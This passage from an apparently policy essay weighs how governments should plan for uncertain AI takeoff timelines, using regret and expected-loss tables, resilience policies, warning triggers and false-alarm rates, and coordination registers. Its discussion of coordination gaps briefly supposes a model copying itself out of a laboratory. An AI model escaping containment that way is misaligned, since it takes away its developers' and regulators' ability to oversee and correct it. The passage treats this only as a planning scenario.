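If takeoff is early and fast, the all-in plan does best, with a loss of 40. The staged plan has a loss of 55 in that scenario, so its regret is 15. This is its maximum regret across all the scenarios, compared with 20 for the all-in plan and 60 for waiting. The staged plan therefore has the lowest maximum regret, which can be calculated without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

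Three forecasters who do have probabilities would each choose a different plan:

| Chance of early and fast / early and slow / late | Expected loss, all-in | Expected loss, waiting | Expected loss, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | **37** | 79 | 45 |
| 32% / 8% / 60% | 33.2 | 41.2 | **28.6** |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 30.5 | **16** | 17.5 |

A government that agreed with the forecaster in the top row would accept 8 extra units of expected loss by choosing the staged plan, in exchange for protection in scenarios it considers unlikely. That tradeoff makes sense if its advisers are deadlocked. If they all think an early, fast takeoff is about 70% likely, the government would be ignoring useful information by hedging this way.

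With these losses, the all-in plan always beats the staged plan if an early, fast takeoff is more than 50% likely, and never does if it is less than 25% likely. In between, the better plan depends on how the remaining probability splits between the other two worlds. Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil gives it about 20%. If those figures applied to the early, fast world, Kokotajlo should favour the all-in plan and Erdil the staged one. Looking for a robust plan therefore can't settle every dispute between them, though both should reject waiting.

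### Where the regret rule goes wrong

The rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. Lempert and colleagues point out that the rule can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster, that it counts an opinion the same whether one person holds it or a thousand do, and that participants can manipulate the result by misstating their views.

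The ranking can also depend on a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser proposes closing every large data centre tomorrow, which would lose 30 if takeoff is early and fast and 80 otherwise. Adding this option lowers the best possible loss in the early and fast world from 40 to 30, which raises the staged plan's largest regret from 15 to 25. The all-in plan's largest regret stays at 20, so it now ranks first, even though neither plan's losses have changed.

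The losses are also guesses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis that relies on probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither useful past cases nor a precise model. They add that nobody can quantify each policy's consequences either, or sometimes even tell whether it would help or harm.

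That is a good reason to distrust a precise expected loss, but it also counts against the regret table. If the staged plan lost 65 instead of 55 in the early and fast world, its largest regret would be 25 and the all-in plan would rank first. An analyst should therefore vary the losses as well as the worlds to see whether the plan still does well. People also disagree about what counts as a loss, which is one reason Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts to develop robust solutions with the public and decision-makers.

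### Which policies depend on the date

Governments rarely choose between whole packages like those in the table. They can sort individual policies, as Sarma and colleagues do, by how much each depends on when advanced AI arrives.

| When to act | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now, because the policy helps at any date | Testing AI models independently, tracking how much AI research AI does, protecting whistleblowers | It is useful even if takeoff is late or slow |
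| Now, because the work takes years | Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing, reforming unemployment insurance | It won't be ready if it starts when takeoff does |
| When evidence arrives | Strict limits on AI research, larger payments to people who lose their jobs | It does harm or wastes money if the forecast is wrong |

Tracking AI's share of research is among the easiest measures to justify. Genewein and colleagues call it relatively modest but say it might bring disproportionate benefits for forecasting progress and perhaps for steering it.

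The reason for the middle row is that institutions move slowly. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the ability to regulate AI now but hold off on most of the regulation. Recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that begins once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. Detailed rules written too early easily miss their target and are hard to change. For example, the United States passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

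Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on this, arguing that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost when the stakes are comparable to the Industrial Revolution. This is too generous, because an expert who joins one programme can't also work on another, so even a government with unlimited money would have to choose. But their division between capacity and rules is sensible, and it works for individual policies too. Sarma and colleagues would start paying displaced workers only once job losses show up in the data, but would build the payment system in advance, because that takes years of legislative and administrative work.

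Safety and security measures need a different kind of evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if its developer never sells it. Governments therefore have to test models before release, and Sarma and colleagues advise them to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning for this.

They also say that support for domestic AI research should continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes and training take years to produce results. But if a fast takeoff is dangerous, money that speeds up AI research could bring the danger closer. The advice is therefore less robust than it looks, because whether the spending helps depends on questions that forecasters dispute.

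### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did, and they doubt that it will escape human control. In case they are mistaken, they recommend policies that build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong, whatever the source.

Three groups of resilience policies have been called "no regret". The first protects institutions that any shock could damage, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical staff in government and requiring developers to be more open. The third provides direct defences, including early warning systems and a duty to report incidents. These policies cost money and staff time, so they have some regret in the technical sense, but it is hard to think of a future in which they would leave a government much worse off.

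A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives practical examples. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. None of these measures requires knowing whether an attacker used AI.

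Kapoor and Narayanan prefer such defences to restrictions on who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions delay wider access by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. But how much that delay matters depends on the speed of takeoff. Three months is a third of a nine-month takeoff, and a model three months behind could be far weaker than the leader. Resilience also requires action by thousands of organisations, many of which would barely have started by the end of such a takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this sort of coordination, which makes a quick presidential order look attractive by comparison.

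Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their fourth group of policies isn't robust. Encouraging competition, releasing models openly and dividing power among several regulators would make it harder for any company or government to dominate. The same policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, because containing one might require central control over the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can reorganize its regulators, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open releases of the most capable models therefore need stronger evidence than the other policies in the group.

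### Triggers that come too late

A staged plan holds back part of its budget, so it needs triggers that signal when to release it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of a long timeline if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The best triggers are results that would change the choice of plan. The forecaster who gives an early, fast takeoff a 32% chance prefers the staged plan. If progress at a leading laboratory doubled again within a year without its stock of chips growing faster, her probability would rise to about 72%, as in the earlier calculation, and the all-in plan would have the lower expected loss (37 against 44). She should also allow for the all-in plan doing less good if the government adopted it a year late.

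The main weakness of triggers is that they may leave too little time to respond. Suppose a government needs three months to detect that a takeoff has begun and another twelve to put its response in place. If the takeoff lasts three years, the response is ready after 15 months, with 21 months to go. If it lasts nine months, it ends six months before the response is ready. Better detection alone wouldn't solve this, because even if the government noticed the takeoff on its first day, its response would be ready three months after the takeoff ended.

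The government could set the trigger at an earlier stage. Suppose it wants the response in place by the time AI makes a laboratory's researchers nine times as fast, which would double the pace of progress on Cotra's simple assumptions. The gain over working without AI is then 8. If that gain doubles every five months, it grows eightfold in the 15 months that detection and response take, so it is 1 when they begin. The trigger therefore has to be a labour uplift of 2, meaning that researchers work twice as fast as they would without AI. AI would also reach that level in many futures where its help soon levels off.

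That means acting when AI has only doubled researchers' speed, which it would also do in many futures where the speedup soon levels off.

Governments also need to check the signs often enough to catch rapid change. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. An agency that reviewed this share once a year could find it negligible one year and well past the agency's threshold the next.

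### False alarms

An early trigger will often be a false alarm. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, and a warning sign appears 90% of the time when a fast takeoff is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. Out of 100 cases, the sign appears in 9 of the 10 with a fast takeoff and 18 of the 90 without one, so two-thirds of the alarms are false.

Waiting for a second, independent sign of the same quality cuts the share of false alarms to 31%, but the government then misses 19% of fast takeoffs instead of 10%. The improvement also depends on the signs being independent, and two measures from the same company's benchmark scores tend to be wrong together.

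How many false alarms a government should accept depends on how it responds to them. An action that does 1 unit of harm and prevents a loss of 40 is worth taking after the first sign, when the chance of a fast takeoff is 33%. A pause that does 20 units of harm to prevent the same loss is worth it only if the chance is above 50%, so the government should wait for the second sign, which raises the chance to 69%. It can therefore put inspectors on site at the first sign and keep more drastic measures for later.

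### Authorising actions in advance

The government in the earlier example would probably spend much of its twelve-month response drafting rules, debating them and finding staff. If a legislature did this work beforehand and cut the response to two months, the government would be ready five months into a nine-month takeoff, with four months left.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and would rather use indicators to prompt a reassessment. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose a threshold in advance, argue about what it means when AI crosses it, and can't foresee what the situation will require.

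A reassessment works well in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could use up most of the remaining time. Steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as more frequent reports or tighter security, seem worth triggering automatically, despite the occasional mistake. A pause does enough harm that people who know the circumstances should decide whether to start one, though they could agree beforehand on who decides and by what deadline. The deadline matters because, as Lempert and colleagues warn, decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice.

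Kapoor and Narayanan object to emergency powers because they bypass the normal process that holds governments to account, and because each new technology could bring demands for more of them. Advance authorisation answers part of this objection, since the legislature debates the powers before the emergency and can make them expire. But it doesn't stop a government from falsely declaring that a trigger has occurred, so someone outside the government also needs access to the evidence.

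### Who can see the signs

AI companies hold most of that evidence. Sarma and colleagues list the number of experiments that AI agents run, how often they fail, and how much of the code and experimental design the agents produce. Companies could record these figures in a standard form now, even if they share them only later. Each company has a reason to withhold the figures, which could help competitors or attract regulators. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

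Laws that require companies to report incidents provide only part of the missing information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the European Union's reporting duty and warns that incidents could go unreported. Even a complete record of where AI had caused trouble may reveal little about how fast a laboratory's research is going.

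Companies do have their own triggers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading developers with clear internal thresholds and firm commitments, but points out that each policy covers one company and treats each type of danger separately. For instance, it is unclear who would do what if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but failed to improve itself. In a crisis, companies and officials would be discussing such questions for the first time, or without knowing how the others would react.

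Uncertainty about thresholds can prevent cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players together had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to give too little.

Mengesha proposes a register of planned responses, kept by a public authority that could let only the organisations involved see it. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state in advance what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a system. International rules on disease outbreaks are a precedent,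 since they already require countries to report certain events within a fixed time.

Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own trigger. That would make their promises more credible but also give them a reason to set the trigger so high that they never reach it. The authority would therefore have to judge the triggers themselves as well as whether companies act on them, which would require the same internal figures that companies are reluctant to share.
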